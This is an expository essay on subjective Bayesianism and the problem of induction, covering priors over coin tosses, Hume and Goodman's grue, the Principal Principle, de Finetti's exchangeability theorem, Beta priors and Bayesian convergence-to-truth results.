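Someone can have Ben's credences without being certain that the coin is fair. In *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, Schwarz considers a person who is about to see 101 ravens, each either black or white, and who gives equal credence to every possible sequence of colours. After a hundred black ravens, only two sequences remain possible, one ending in black and the other in white. They still have equal credence, so the person's credence that the last raven will be black is 1/2, as it was at the start.

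The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried in the mid-twentieth century to construct a logic of induction, considered a measure of this kind. It gives equal weight to every complete description of which individuals have which properties. Carnap rejected it because it makes past cases irrelevant to new ones. He at first preferred a measure that gives equal weight to each possible *number* of individuals with a property, then divides that weight equally among the arrangements with that number. For a coin, this measure yields Ann's credences. With three tosses, each number of heads from zero to three gets 1/4, so the one sequence with three heads gets 1/4, while the three sequences with two heads get 1/12 each.

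The principle of indifference leads to Ben's credences if we apply it to sequences and to Ann's if we apply it to proportions of heads, as Smithson explains in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*. An objective Bayesian who hopes the principle will favour Ann therefore needs to say where it applies. Michael Huemer proposed applying it at whatever level is most basic in the order of explanation. The coin's chance of landing heads explains the results, so on this proposal we should spread our credence evenly over the possible chances, as Ann does.

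Smithson objects that this assumes the chance stays the same. On a rival hypothesis, the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads for the first hundred tosses and a chance of 0 after that. This hypothesis makes any results in the first hundred tosses as probable as Ann's does, so those results cannot shift credence from one to the other. If someone divides their credence equally between the two hypotheses, then after a hundred heads their credence that the next toss will land heads is 1/2 × 101/102, or about 0.495. Someone who began with more credence in the rival would expect tails even more strongly. Most of us would say that the rival deserves a much lower prior, but coherence does not require anyone to give it one.

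### Hume and grue

These priors make precise a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume asked what reasoning could take us from observed cases to unobserved ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he considered two kinds of argument and rejected both. A demonstrative argument would have to show that a change in the course of nature is contradictory, and it isn't. A probable argument would be circular, because such arguments already assume that the future will resemble the past. The construction of P extends Hume's first point from possibility to credence, since we can consistently be nearly certain, and not just suppose, that nature will change after a hundred heads.

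In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder by asking which patterns we should expect to continue. In a simplified version of his example, an emerald is "grue" if it is among the first hundred we examine and is green, or comes later and is blue. If the first hundred are all green, they are also all grue. If we expect the next one to be green because all the others were, why not expect it to be grue, and therefore blue?

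Conditionalization does not favour either hypothesis when both entail the evidence. Suppose you have credence 0.01 that all emeralds are green, 0.02 that all are grue, and 0.05 that the first hundred will be green. Both hypotheses entail that the first hundred will be green, so seeing that they are divides your credence in each hypothesis by 0.05. Your credence in "all green" rises to 0.2 and your credence in "all grue" to 0.4, so you still consider "all grue" twice as probable as "all green".

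Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, describes how someone could come to favour "all green" over its grue-like rivals by giving them all positive credence. There is a rival for every cut-off point, not only the hundredth emerald, but only finitely many can have as much credence as "all green", since otherwise the credences would add up to more than 1. If emeralds keep turning out green, they will eventually refute all of those, and "all green" will then be more probable than any single remaining rival. This could take any number of emeralds, depending on the prior, and it can happen only if "all green" had positive credence to begin with. Nobody can defend giving it positive credence by saying that they gave every possible sequence of colours a chance, since almost all of the sequences must have credence 0. Howson concludes that the inductive assumption Hume was looking for is in the prior.

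Goodman's example also shows that it is unclear what it means to expect observed patterns to continue. Schwarz calls a raven "blight" if it is among the first hundred and black, or comes later and is white. Suppose someone's credences about blight ravens match Ann's credences about heads. After a hundred black ravens, all of them blight, this person has credence 101/102 that the next will be blight, and so only 1/102 that it will be black. They project past frequencies just as Ann does, but they classify ravens by whether they are blight rather than by colour.

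Brian Skyrms finds some reassurance in cases like this, because anyone whose credences have the right kind of symmetry, under some way of classifying the results, will expect the frequencies of those results to continue. Schwarz thinks this gives in to scepticism. The problem was to explain why someone who expects a white raven after a hundred black ones is *irrational*, and on Skyrms's view they may only be using different categories. This criticism seems fair if there are norms about what evidence supports. But a strict subjective Bayesian denies that there are any such norms beyond coherence, and so must accept that this person is rational.

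### Whether a logic must justify its premises

Howson accepts Hume's argument but does not think it counts against Bayesianism. Deductive logic doesn't determine which premises to accept. From "all emeralds are grue" and "this emerald comes after the hundredth", it follows that this emerald is blue. The conclusion is absurd, but the fault is in the first premise, not the logic. Howson follows Ramsey in treating the probability axioms as laws of consistency for partial belief, and regards prior credences as premises. On this view, Cleo reasons correctly from a strange premise when she expects tails after a hundred heads.

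If Hume is right that observations alone cannot justify predictions, we should expect to be free to choose our priors. A logic that fixed how confident everyone should be that a coin will land heads after a hundred heads would have to include some further assumption about the world. Howson adds that Hume gives us no reason to think the assumptions scientists usually make are false. Evolution even suggests that they are mostly reliable, though using it to justify them would be circular.

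This is a good answer to the complaint that Bayesianism fails where another theory of inference could succeed without assumptions. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the comparison. People have built substantive theories of inductive inference on top of deductive logic, so the comparison suggests that we should also build one on top of the probability axioms.

The comparison with logic also supports less than subjective Bayesians need. A logician can call an argument valid without saying that it is rational to believe its premises. But subjective Bayesians say that *every* coherent prior is rational, which is like saying that it is rational to believe any consistent premises. Showing that Cleo reasons validly from her prior does not show that the prior is rational. Howson avoids this difficulty by offering only an account of logic, not of rationality.

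### Whether conditionalization needs justified priors

Howson's approach separates the justification of inductive reasoning from the justification of the opinions it starts from and leads to. *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson, 2025) reconstructs this approach by drawing on Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that inquiry has to begin with the opinions we already have, even if they are prejudices. On this view, people need reasons only for changing their opinions, and conditionalization is the rule for changing them.

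De Canson argues that this separation fails, starting from an ambiguity in conditionalization. On a "wide-scope" reading, the rule only forbids the combination of having a certain prior, learning E and then adopting a posterior that doesn't match. It leaves open which part is at fault. On a "narrow-scope" reading, anyone who has that prior and learns E *ought* to adopt the matching posterior. Only the narrow-scope reading determines what Cleo should believe after a hundred heads, so a rule of inductive inference has to be narrow-scope.

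But conditionalization requires people to keep as much of their prior as the evidence allows. If Cleo's credence of 0.9 in the special stream is mere prejudice, it is unclear why she should keep it. Greaves and Wallace's expected-accuracy argument does not help, because it shows only that conditionalizing is the best plan *according to the prior*, which gives her no reason to follow the plan if the prior itself is unjustified. De Canson concludes that a Bayesian must either justify the priors, which coherence cannot do, or give up conditionalization as the logic of induction. Ramsey did the latter and judged habits of thought by their results.

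This is a strong objection to anyone who calls Cleo's prior baseless but insists that she ought to be nearly certain of tails after a hundred heads. It is less clear that the objection works from Cleo's own point of view. Her prior describes what she believes, and Peirce would let her rely on it until she has a reason to doubt it. De Canson argues that because conditionalizers must *endorse* their priors, those priors must be *justified*, and a follower of Peirce could reject that inference. But this reply only explains why Cleo would follow her prior, and gives the rest of us no reason to think her conclusion is justified.

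Howson could also avoid the objection in another way, since de Canson acknowledges that the reconstruction goes beyond Howson's own claims. In *Hume's Problem*, Howson denies that conditionalization is sound in general. He compares it to a rule that anyone who accepts "if A then B" today and learns A tomorrow must then accept B. This rule is unsound because learning A might lead the person to give up "if A then B" instead. Similarly, seeing a hundred heads might lead Cleo to abandon her low conditional credence in another head. Consistency requires her to conditionalize only if she keeps her old conditional credences.

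On this version of the view, Cleo isn't obliged to follow a baseless prior, but neither is Ann obliged to follow hers. After seeing a hundred heads, Ann could drop her conditional credences, expect tails, and still be consistent at every moment.

In *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Strevens (2004) agrees with Howson that the Bayesian machinery does not by itself determine which inductive inferences we should make. But he argues that Bayesian theory, as people usually apply it, constrains those inferences through the norm of deferring to chance.

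## Known chances and exchangeability as sources of learning

The norm of deferring to chance connects opinions about the objective chances of events with opinions about whether those events will happen. Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* introduced the standard version by asking what you should believe about a coin toss at noon. If you are sure that the coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and know nothing else relevant, your credence in heads should be 0.5. Suppose you also know that the coin landed heads on 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you remain sure that the chance is 50 per cent. Your credence should still be 0.5, because the earlier results bear on this toss only through what they indicate about the chance. It may be unreasonable to stay so sure of the chance, but that is a different fault from failing to defer to it.

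If you are unsure of the chance of an event, your credence in the event should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. In Lewis's example, you have credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 0.5, credence 0.22 that it is 0.35 and credence 0.51 that it is 0.8. Your credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

Lewis called the general norm the Principal Principle:

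Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

The chance here is the chance at a particular time, and E is any further evidence that is "admissible" at that time. Cr stands for the credences of an agent who has no evidence yet. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) calls this agent a "superbaby", a word borrowed from Lewis. The principle also affects the agent's later beliefs, because she conditionalizes these initial credences on everything she learns.

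### Admissible evidence

The principle needs some restriction on E. If E includes the information that A is false, the probability axioms require credence 0 in A whatever its chance was, as Schwarz points out in *Can evidence be inadmissible?* Less direct evidence causes the same problem. In an example from *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, a reliable crystal ball shows you that a fair coin will land heads. Your credence in heads should then be close to 1, even though you know the chance is 0.5.

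Roughly, evidence is admissible if it affects your credence in A only by affecting your opinion about A's chance. Lewis had no exact definition, but he suggested that facts about what has happened up to the time in question, and facts about how chances depend on what has happened, are generally admissible. But a seer's prophecy is a fact about the past that may reveal how the coin will land. Information about later chances can also be inadmissible. Suppose you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 with a 42 per cent chance of reaching the center by noon. If you learned then that your chance would drop to 26 per cent by 11:30, you would know that you were going to take some wrong turns.

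Admissibility matters to subjective Bayesians because some philosophers have argued that the Principal Principle, with a generous view of what is admissible, implies a version of the principle of indifference. Suppose you have credence 0.9 that it is raining in Lima, and someone truthful tells you that a fair coin landed heads if and only if it is raining there. You think the coin and the weather are unrelated, so your credence in heads rises to 0.9. But if this information were admissible, your credence in heads would have to stay at 0.5, which is possible only if your credence in rain was also 0.5, so the Principal Principle would dictate your opinion about the weather. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* rejects this conclusion. The obvious claim to question is that the information is admissible, since it changed your credence in heads without changing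 your opinion about the chance.

The principle also conflicts with some accounts of what chances are. Suppose the chance of heads is the proportion of heads among all the tosses a coin ever undergoes, and a coin is tossed only ten times. A chance of 1/2 would then guarantee exactly five heads, so your credence in ten heads, given that chance, should be 0. But if the tosses are independent, ten heads have a chance of 1/1024, so the principle requires a credence of 1/1024. Schwarz (2025) notes in *De Finetti's Gambit* that a more sophisticated theory of chance, which Lewis adopted later, conflicts with the principle in a similar way. Lewis eventually replaced the principle with a variant. The difficulty doesn't arise if chances are separate from the pattern of results, as the coin examples below assume.

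### A coin with bias 0.4 or 0.6

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the principle works in practice with a coin that has a bias of either 0.4 or 0.6 towards heads. Bayes' theorem needs the agent's credence in the evidence given each hypothesis, which statisticians call the likelihood. The Principal Principle fixes these likelihoods at 0.4 and 0.6 for a single head. If p is the agent's prior credence that the bias is 0.4, her posterior after one head is

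0.4p / [0.4p + 0.6(1 − p)].

This is 0.4 if p was 0.5, and about 0.86 if p was 0.9. Both agents treat the head as equally strong evidence for a bias of 0.6. A head multiplies the ratio of their credence in 0.6 to that in 0.4 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a tail divides it by 1.5. If 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads, there are 20 more heads than tails, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

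The principle does not constrain the initial ratio. After those 100 tosses, someone who began with credence 0.5 in a bias of 0.6 has credence 0.9997 in it. Someone who began with one in a thousand has credence 0.77, and someone who began with one in a billion has only about three in a million. If heads keep coming up 60 per cent of the time, this last person will reach 0.97 after 300 tosses in all, but someone who began with credence 0 will stay at 0.

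Without the principle, someone could have credence 0.6 in heads given a bias of 0.4, and credence 0.4 in heads given a bias of 0.6. They would treat each head as evidence that the coin favours tails, which seems perverse. Yet if they start with credence 0.5 in each bias, their credences about the tosses are exactly those of someone who starts the same way but obeys the principle. The two differ only in which bias they think explains the results.

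An agent can combine any coherent prior over data streams with the Principal Principle by adopting suitable opinions about chance. For example, the contrarian's credence in heads after h heads and t tails is (t + 1)/(h + t + 2). They could be certain that this formula gives the coin's *chance* of landing heads, so that the chance falls each time the coin lands heads. Lewis allows chances to depend on earlier results in this way. He would not allow the contrarian to be certain, because he thinks a reasonable initial credence function gives some credence to every consistent theory of chance, but he sets no minimum for that credence. So when the principle seems to make people learn from experience, they are also assuming that the chance of heads is the same on every toss and that the tosses are independent.

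### Whether deference to chance is part of coherence

Someone can be certain that the chance of heads is 0.5 and still have credence 0.9 in heads without violating the probability axioms. Lewis stated his principle as a condition on *reasonable* initial credences and did not try to say what makes them reasonable. He defended it mainly by appealing to the answers most of us would give to questions about coins.

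According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew has defended the principle with an accuracy argument and a nonstandard Dutch book argument. An ordinary Dutch book is not available. Someone with credence 0.9 that a coin they know to be fair will land heads would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 on heads, but they don't face a sure loss, because they would gain 10 cents if the coin landed heads. They can be sure only that the chances are against them, since the bet is worth 50 cents when its possible returns are weighted by their chances. Likewise, a credence of 0.9 in heads has a chance-weighted average Brier score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. These are good reasons to change one's credence if chances are the right weights to use. But a person who doubts that chances should guide their credences can also doubt that chances should guide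 how they evaluate bets and accuracy.

The best argument for counting the principle as part of coherence is that deferring to chance is part of what it means to believe that something is a chance. Lewis thought that the principle captures everything we know about chance. If so, someone who is certain that heads has a chance of 0.5, but confidently expects heads without any special information, either has conflicting opinions or does not mean what we mean by "chance".

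This case is weaker if chance is a basic physical quantity. Schwarz imagines God creating a world by turning a dial to set the chance of heads and then choosing how each toss lands. Every sequence of results is compatible with every dial setting other than 0 or 1. It is then hard to see why opinions about the dial should constrain opinions about the tosses, or why the tosses should be evidence about the dial. A principle linking the two looks like a substantive addition to coherence.

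### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti avoided this problem by denying that objective chances exist. This seems to leave him unable to explain the probability that an atom will decay within a year, which physicists look up in tables. As Gillies (2000) explains in *The subjective theory*, Ramsey dealt with such cases by accepting two concepts of probability, whereas de Finetti tried to explain even these apparently objective probabilities as degrees of belief. His explanation, which he developed at length in *La prévision* (1937), relies on exchangeability.

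An agent's credences about a series of tosses are exchangeable if she gives the same credence to any two finite runs with the same numbers of heads and tails, whatever their order. Ann, for example, gives credence 1/12 to each of the three runs with two heads and one tail. Ben's credences are exchangeable too, but Cleo's are not, because she is confident that the tails will come after a hundred heads. Exchangeability does not imply independence, since Ann becomes more confident of heads whenever she sees one.

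De Finetti proved that if an agent's credences are exchangeable for an endless series of tosses, there is exactly one way to spread credence over the possible biases, θ, that yields them:

Cr(a particular run of h heads and t tails) = E[θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ].

E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by this spread. The bracketed expression is the probability of the run if the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability θ. The agent therefore has the same credences as someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, treats the tosses as independent given that bias, and obeys the Principal Principle.

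Schwarz sketches a proof that uses only finite runs. Suppose there will be N tosses, half of which will land heads. By exchangeability, every arrangement of the heads and tails is equally likely, so observing the first few tosses is like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. With 20 tosses, the probability that the first two both land heads is 10/20 × 9/19, or 0.237. With 1,000 it is 500/1000 × 499/999, or 0.24975. As N grows, it approaches 0.25, the probability for two independent tosses of a fair coin, because removing one ball from a huge urn hardly changes the proportions left. For any other proportion of heads, the probabilities likewise approach those for independent tosses of a coin with that bias. The agent doesn't know the proportion, so her credences approach a weighted average of the credences appropriate to each.

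The theorem fails for a series of fixed finite length. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk 2025) shows how far exchangeable credences can then be from any mixture of independent draws when there are more than two possible results. If seven cards with different numbers are shuffled and dealt out, their order is exchangeable and the seven numbers are certain to be different. Seven independent draws from any fixed distribution would produce seven different numbers with a probability of at most 7!/7⁷, or 0.6 per cent. But Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that if an agent's credences about a short run of tosses are part of exchangeable credences about a much longer run, they are nearly a mixture of the kind de Finetti described. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the longer run. An agent who has not fixed the number of tosses in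 advance can treat the series as potentially infinite, and de Finetti's theorem then applies.

De Finetti concluded that science does not need objective chance. Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms likewise write that "if we dispense with objective chance, nothing is lost". Bayesians usually infer chances from results using Bayes' theorem, the Principal Principle and the assumption that tosses are independent given the chance. An agent with exchangeable credences can make all the same calculations, but "her credence that the bias is between 0.6 and 0.7" is then just shorthand for a feature of her credences about tosses. This explains why results are evidence about the bias.

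Schwarz thinks this is an exaggeration. Someone who strictly follows de Finetti cannot say that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds, because there is no such fact. If another scientist's credences have different symmetries, so that for them the half-life is 42 years, neither scientist is objectively wrong. Schwarz would prefer to say that the second scientist's prior is irrational, but that means giving up subjective Bayesianism. A committed subjectivist has to accept these consequences, but can reply that scientists could still do all the calculations they do now.

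### How fast exchangeable agents learn

Exchangeability leaves the spread of credence over biases entirely open. Statisticians often choose a spread from the Beta family, in which the density at θ is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹,

where a and b are positive numbers. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it is Ann's prior. The average value of θ under Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), which is therefore the agent's credence that the first toss will land heads.

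After h heads in n tosses, Bayes' theorem multiplies the density at each θ by θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ, the probability of those results given that bias. The new density is proportional to

θᵃ⁺ʰ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ʰ⁻¹,

which is the density of Beta(a + h, b + n − h). The agent's credence that the next toss will land heads is the average value of θ under this new distribution:

(a + h)/(a + b + n).

She adds 1 to a for each head and 1 to b for each tail. Schwarz stresses how much work this saves, since 50 tosses have more than a quadrillion possible sequences and she only needs to track two numbers. For Ann the formula becomes (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Pierre-Simon Laplace's "rule of succession". *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) discusses this rule in connection with the old question of how confident we should be that the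 sun will rise tomorrow.

The sum a + b measures how resistant the agent is to new evidence. Her prior has the same influence on her prediction as a + b earlier tosses, a of which landed heads, would have on someone who simply predicted the observed proportion. The three priors below all start with credence 0.5 in heads but respond very differently when 80 per cent of the tosses land heads:

| Prior | After 80 heads in 100 | After 8,000 heads in 10,000 |
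|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.600 | 0.794 |
| Beta(1000, 1000) | 0.514 | 0.750 |

Someone with the Beta(1000, 1000) prior begins more than 99 per cent sure that the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. That would be a sensible opinion about an ordinary coin they had examined carefully, but they can hold it coherently without having examined the coin.

If the proportion of heads stays at 80 per cent, an agent with prior Beta(a, a) needs 58a tosses before her credence in heads reaches 0.79. That is 58 tosses for Ann and 58,000 for the agent in the last row. If a is a trillion, the agent needs 58 trillion tosses, which would take about 1.8 million years at one toss a second. Yet all these priors have full support, because the formula never gives heads or tails a credence of 0, whatever the results.

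Full support therefore sets no limit on how slowly a person may learn. For any number of tosses, we can choose a and b large enough that no results will move the person's credence noticeably. Someone who starts with a and b both equal to 24.5 million, for example, will have credence 0.51 in heads after seeing a million heads in a row.

### What exchangeability rules out

Exchangeability for an endless series does rule out learning in the wrong direction. By de Finetti's theorem, the agent's credence that the first toss will land heads is E[θ], and her credence that the first two will both land heads is E[θ²]. Her credence in a second head after seeing one is therefore

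E[θ²]/E[θ].

The variance of θ, E[θ²] − (E[θ])², measures how widely the agent's credence is spread and cannot be negative. So E[θ²] is at least (E[θ])², and her credence in a second head after a first, E[θ²]/E[θ], is at least E[θ], her original credence in heads. Ann's credence rises from 1/2 to (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. The same argument applies after any results, because an agent's credences about the remaining tosses are still exchangeable, so a head can never make her less confident of another.

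This excludes the contrarian, and also the person who treats a coin like an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls, drawn without replacement. If the urn holds 20 balls, drawing a black one lowers the credence that the next will be black from 1/2 to 9/19. If it holds a million, the first draw lowers that credence by only about 1/2,000,000. Such decreases are possible because the urn eventually runs out, but they are impossible in an endless exchangeable series.

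Ben satisfies the condition without learning anything. He puts all his credence on a bias of 1/2, so the variance is 0 and his credence in heads never changes. Other exchangeable agents learn only up to a point. If someone is certain that the bias is either 0.4 or 0.6, their credence in heads will be very close to 0.6 after they see 80 heads in 100 tosses. It will never exceed 0.6, even if the proportion of heads stays at 80 per cent forever.

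### Why exchangeability is a judgement

De Finetti treated exchangeability as an opinion that someone may or may not have about a particular series, and there are good reasons not to require it. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz gives an example in which the first 20 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, starting with heads. Most of us would expect heads next, but Ann's credence in heads is (10 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 1/2, just as it would be after ten heads and ten tails in any other order. Because she thinks order is irrelevant, she cannot learn from the alternating pattern.

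A small change to Ann's prior would fix this. Suppose someone gives credence 0.01 to the data stream that alternates forever and 0.99 to Ann's view. After the 20 alternating tosses, their credence in heads on the next toss is about 0.99999. Most people would consider this person more reasonable than Ann, but their prior has the same structure as Cleo's, with some credence on one special stream and the rest on Ann's view. A rule that required exchangeability to exclude Cleo would exclude this person too.

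Schwarz concludes that rational priors are not exchangeable, because a rational person should leave room for many patterns. But if such a person supposes that the series follows none of a finite list of patterns, their credences under that supposition might still be a mixture of unknown biases. De Finetti's theorem would then describe one part of their opinion. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz adds that people with limited memories may have little choice but to rely on symmetries of this kind. This would explain why we reason as if there were chances, though it would not show that ideally rational people must.

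Exchangeability also depends on how one describes the results. De Finetti's theorem applies to Ann's credences about heads and tails, and equally to those of the person in the grue-like example who classifies ravens by whether they are "blight" rather than by colour.

Weaker symmetries suit cases in which order or circumstances matter. An agent watching tosses of a coin and a drawing pin may think that order is irrelevant within each series but that it matters which object produced each result. Her credences are then *partially exchangeable* and behave like a mixture over pairs of biases, one for each object. How much she learns about the pin from the coin's results depends on how her prior relates the two biases.

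Another possibility is *Markov exchangeability*, under which an agent gives two runs the same credence if they start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of transition, such as from heads to tails. If she is also sure that the first result will keep recurring, her credences are a mixture of processes in which the probability of each result depends on the one before. An agent who starts with an even spread over these probabilities will learn the alternating pattern. In the first 20 tosses, all nine tails that had a successor were followed by heads, so after the tenth tail her credence in heads is (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 0.91. But she would miss patterns that depend on more than the previous toss. Schwarz does not think that rationality requires Markov exchangeability either.

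Carnap went in the other direction and added conditions to exchangeability. In his continuum of inductive methods, which he published in 1952, the credence that the next result will be of a given kind depends only on how many results there have been and how many were of that kind. For a coin, the rule is

(h + λ/2)/(n + λ),

where λ is a number that Carnap left open. This is the rule for a Beta prior with a and b both equal to λ/2, so a λ of 2 gives Ann's credences. As λ grows, past results matter less, and an infinite λ gives Ben's. A λ of 0 makes the agent predict exactly the observed proportion, so after a single head she is certain that the next toss will land heads. Full support rules this out, since it requires positive credence in a head followed by a tail, but it permits an infinite λ. Requiring λ to be finite would exclude Ben, but it would still permit a λ of two trillion, and with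 it the agent who needs 1.8 million years of tosses.

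## When a Bayesian's opinions converge to the truth

Exchangeability makes agents respond to observed frequencies, but many coherent priors are not exchangeable. The best-known guarantee of learning requires much less. It applies to everyone who conditionalizes and has countably additive credences, including Cleo and the contrarian. Their posteriors will converge to the truth with probability 1, but each agent's own prior determines that probability, so the guarantee's value depends on how far we trust that prior.

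### The convergence theorem

Take any hypothesis A whose truth value the complete data stream would settle. "Toss 7 lands heads" is one example. "The proportion of heads tends to 0.9" is another, although no finite number of tosses could settle it. Let Pₙ(A) be an agent's posterior in A after n observations. If her prior P is countably additive and gives every finite run of results positive credence, then

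P(Pₙ(A) tends to 1 if A is true and to 0 if A is false) = 1.

In other words, her posterior converges to the truth almost surely. The mathematicians Paul Lévy and Joseph Doob proved results of this kind in the 1930s and 1940s. (Strictly, A must be definable from hypotheses about finite runs by repeated use of "not" and of countably many "and"s and "or"s, but this covers nearly everything one would want to ask about a stream.)

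Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, derives the theorem from a fact about fair gambles. People who conditionalize do not expect the next observation to raise or lower their credence on average, so their successive credences form a martingale, like the funds of a gambler who makes only fair bets. With probability 1, a martingale that stays within fixed limits, as credences do, converges to some value. If the complete stream of observations determines whether A is true, that value is A's truth value.

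There is also a more direct proof, whose steps appear in Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*. With sample numbers, it runs as follows:

1. Find a hypothesis C that finitely many observations decide and that almost certainly has the same truth value as A. Countable additivity guarantees that there is one. Let S be the hypothesis that A and C differ in truth value, and suppose that the agent's prior credence in S is 0.0001.
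2. Consider the finite runs after which her posterior in S would exceed 0.01 for the first time. Given any of these runs, her credence in S is above 0.01, so her prior credence in S is at least 0.01 times her total credence in the runs. That total is therefore at most 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01.
3. Once the observations have decided C, her posterior in A differs from the truth value of C by exactly her posterior in S. So unless S is true or her posterior in S exceeds 0.01 at some point, her posterior in A stays within 0.01 of the truth from then on. Her credence in these exceptions is at most 0.0101.

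With a better choice of C, we can make both the margin of error and the credence in the exceptions as small as we like. To cover every margin at once, we take an infinite list of margins shrinking to zero and choose a C for each, so that the credences in their exceptions add up to at most some small total. Countable additivity ensures that the agent's credence in all the exceptions together is at most that total.

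The proof sets no limit on how many observations C requires, so an agent can satisfy the theorem and still learn as slowly as the one who needs 1.8 million years of tosses.

### Certainty of success and actual success

Ben meets every condition of the theorem, yet his credence that the next toss will land heads is always 1/2, even if the coin lands heads nine times in ten. This is possible because the theorem concerns one fixed hypothesis at a time, whereas "the next toss lands heads" is about a different toss at each stage. Ben's credence in "toss 101 lands heads" stays at 1/2 until he sees toss 101. It then converges to the truth, going to 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it didn't, but only because he saw the result.

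His opinions about the long run are no more responsive, since he is certain from the start that the proportion of heads will tend to 1/2. A prior's failure set for a hypothesis is the set of streams on which the posterior does not converge to the truth about that hypothesis. Ben's failure set here contains every stream on which the proportion of heads does not tend to 1/2. There are uncountably many of these, but he gives the set credence 0, as the theorem requires.

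Ann has failure sets too. There are only countably many streams in which the coin eventually stops landing heads, and she gives each of them credence 0, so she gives credence 0 to the hypothesis that heads will stop. If the coin produces Cleo's special stream, then after a hundred heads and 10,000 tails Ann has credence 0.99 that the next toss will land tails, but her credence that heads have stopped for good is still 0.

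Ann's example shows that posteriors after longer and longer finite runs of data need not approach the answer that the complete stream entails. Huttegger quotes James Joyce's remark that convergence should not surprise us, because in the limit the data are so informative that the agent's prior no longer matters "as a matter of logic". This is true of someone who has seen the complete stream, since it entails the answer, but nobody sees all of it.

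In 1980 Clark Glymour objected that the theorem shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it. This may reassure Bayesians, but it gives nobody else a reason to become one. John Earman had a similar worry about the words "almost surely", since the prior that gives the failures probability zero is the same prior whose success is in doubt. Kevin Kelly preferred to judge a method of inquiry by the data streams on which it succeeds, without weighting them by anyone's prior. On that approach, Ben's failures count against him however improbable he thinks they are.

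The objection is right about what the theorem proves, and Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, likewise describes the result as something that a rational inquirer "believes with certainty". The theorem still shows that countably additive agents never give substantial credence to being misled forever by their own learning rule over hypotheses that the stream settles. An agent who did would have a reason to distrust the rule. But someone who doubts Ben's prior can't use the theorem to conclude that Ben will learn.

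### Consistent priors

One way to answer Glymour is to use the probabilities given by the true hypothesis instead of the agent's own. Suppose that some process, such as tossing a coin or rolling a die, has fixed but unknown chances, and that its results are independent given those chances. Statisticians call a prior *consistent* at a chance hypothesis θ if, when θ is true, there is a chance of 1 that the agent's posterior credence in every region around θ, however small, tends to 1. (This is unrelated to logical consistency.) A prior is consistent without qualification if it is consistent at every chance hypothesis under consideration.

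In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) accuses Bayesians of arrogance over the convergence theorem, but calls consistency the best one can ask for in this setting. No prior can absolutely guarantee convergence to the truth, because a fair coin could land heads one third of the time forever, and any reasonable person who watched it would become convinced that its bias was one third.

Doob proved that, for any prior, the hypotheses at which it is not consistent have a total prior credence of 0. This result has the same weakness as the convergence theorem, since it holds for Ben's prior even though that prior is consistent only at a bias of 1/2.

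Freedman proved in 1963, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, that when there are only finitely many possible results, a prior is consistent at exactly the hypotheses in its support. A hypothesis is in the support if the prior gives positive credence to every region around it, even if it gives credence 0 to the hypothesis itself. Ann's prior is therefore consistent at every bias. Ben gives positive credence to every finite run of results, but the support of his prior over biases contains only 1/2, so his prior is consistent only there.

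Positive credence near the truth is enough because evidence against the other biases accumulates exponentially. Suppose that 600 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads. This result is about 560 million times as probable on a bias of 0.6 as on a bias of 0.5, and after 2,000 tosses with the same proportion of heads, that factor is squared. An agent's credence in biases near 0.6 therefore eventually outweighs her credence in biases further away, however small it was initially, if it was positive.

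*On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives a stronger result for a die with any finite number of sides. If a group of agents all give at least a shared minimum credence to every reasonable region of possible chances, their posteriors concentrate around the observed proportions at a common rate. This holds on *every* sequence of rolls, with no exceptions of probability 0. The result is much closer to what people hope for from a guarantee of learning, but the shared minimum is a demand on priors that coherence does not make.

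### When there are infinitely many possible results

Freedman also showed that having the truth in the prior's support does not guarantee convergence to it when an observation can have infinitely many results, as when we count particles arriving at a detector. If the true hypothesis gives infinitely many results a positive chance, then for any false hypothesis there is a prior that has the truth in its support but whose posterior will, with probability 1, concentrate on the false hypothesis.

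For example, suppose a machine prints positive whole numbers independently, and the chance of printing n is 1/2ⁿ. Finn has credence 1/2 in the false hypothesis that the chance of n is 3/4ⁿ. He divides the other half among hypotheses that are almost right. The hypothesis with cap k is that the machine never prints a number above k, and that the chances of the numbers up to k are the true ones, scaled up to add up to 1. Finn's credence in cap k is proportional to 1/10^(4ᵏ), which shrinks extremely fast as k grows.

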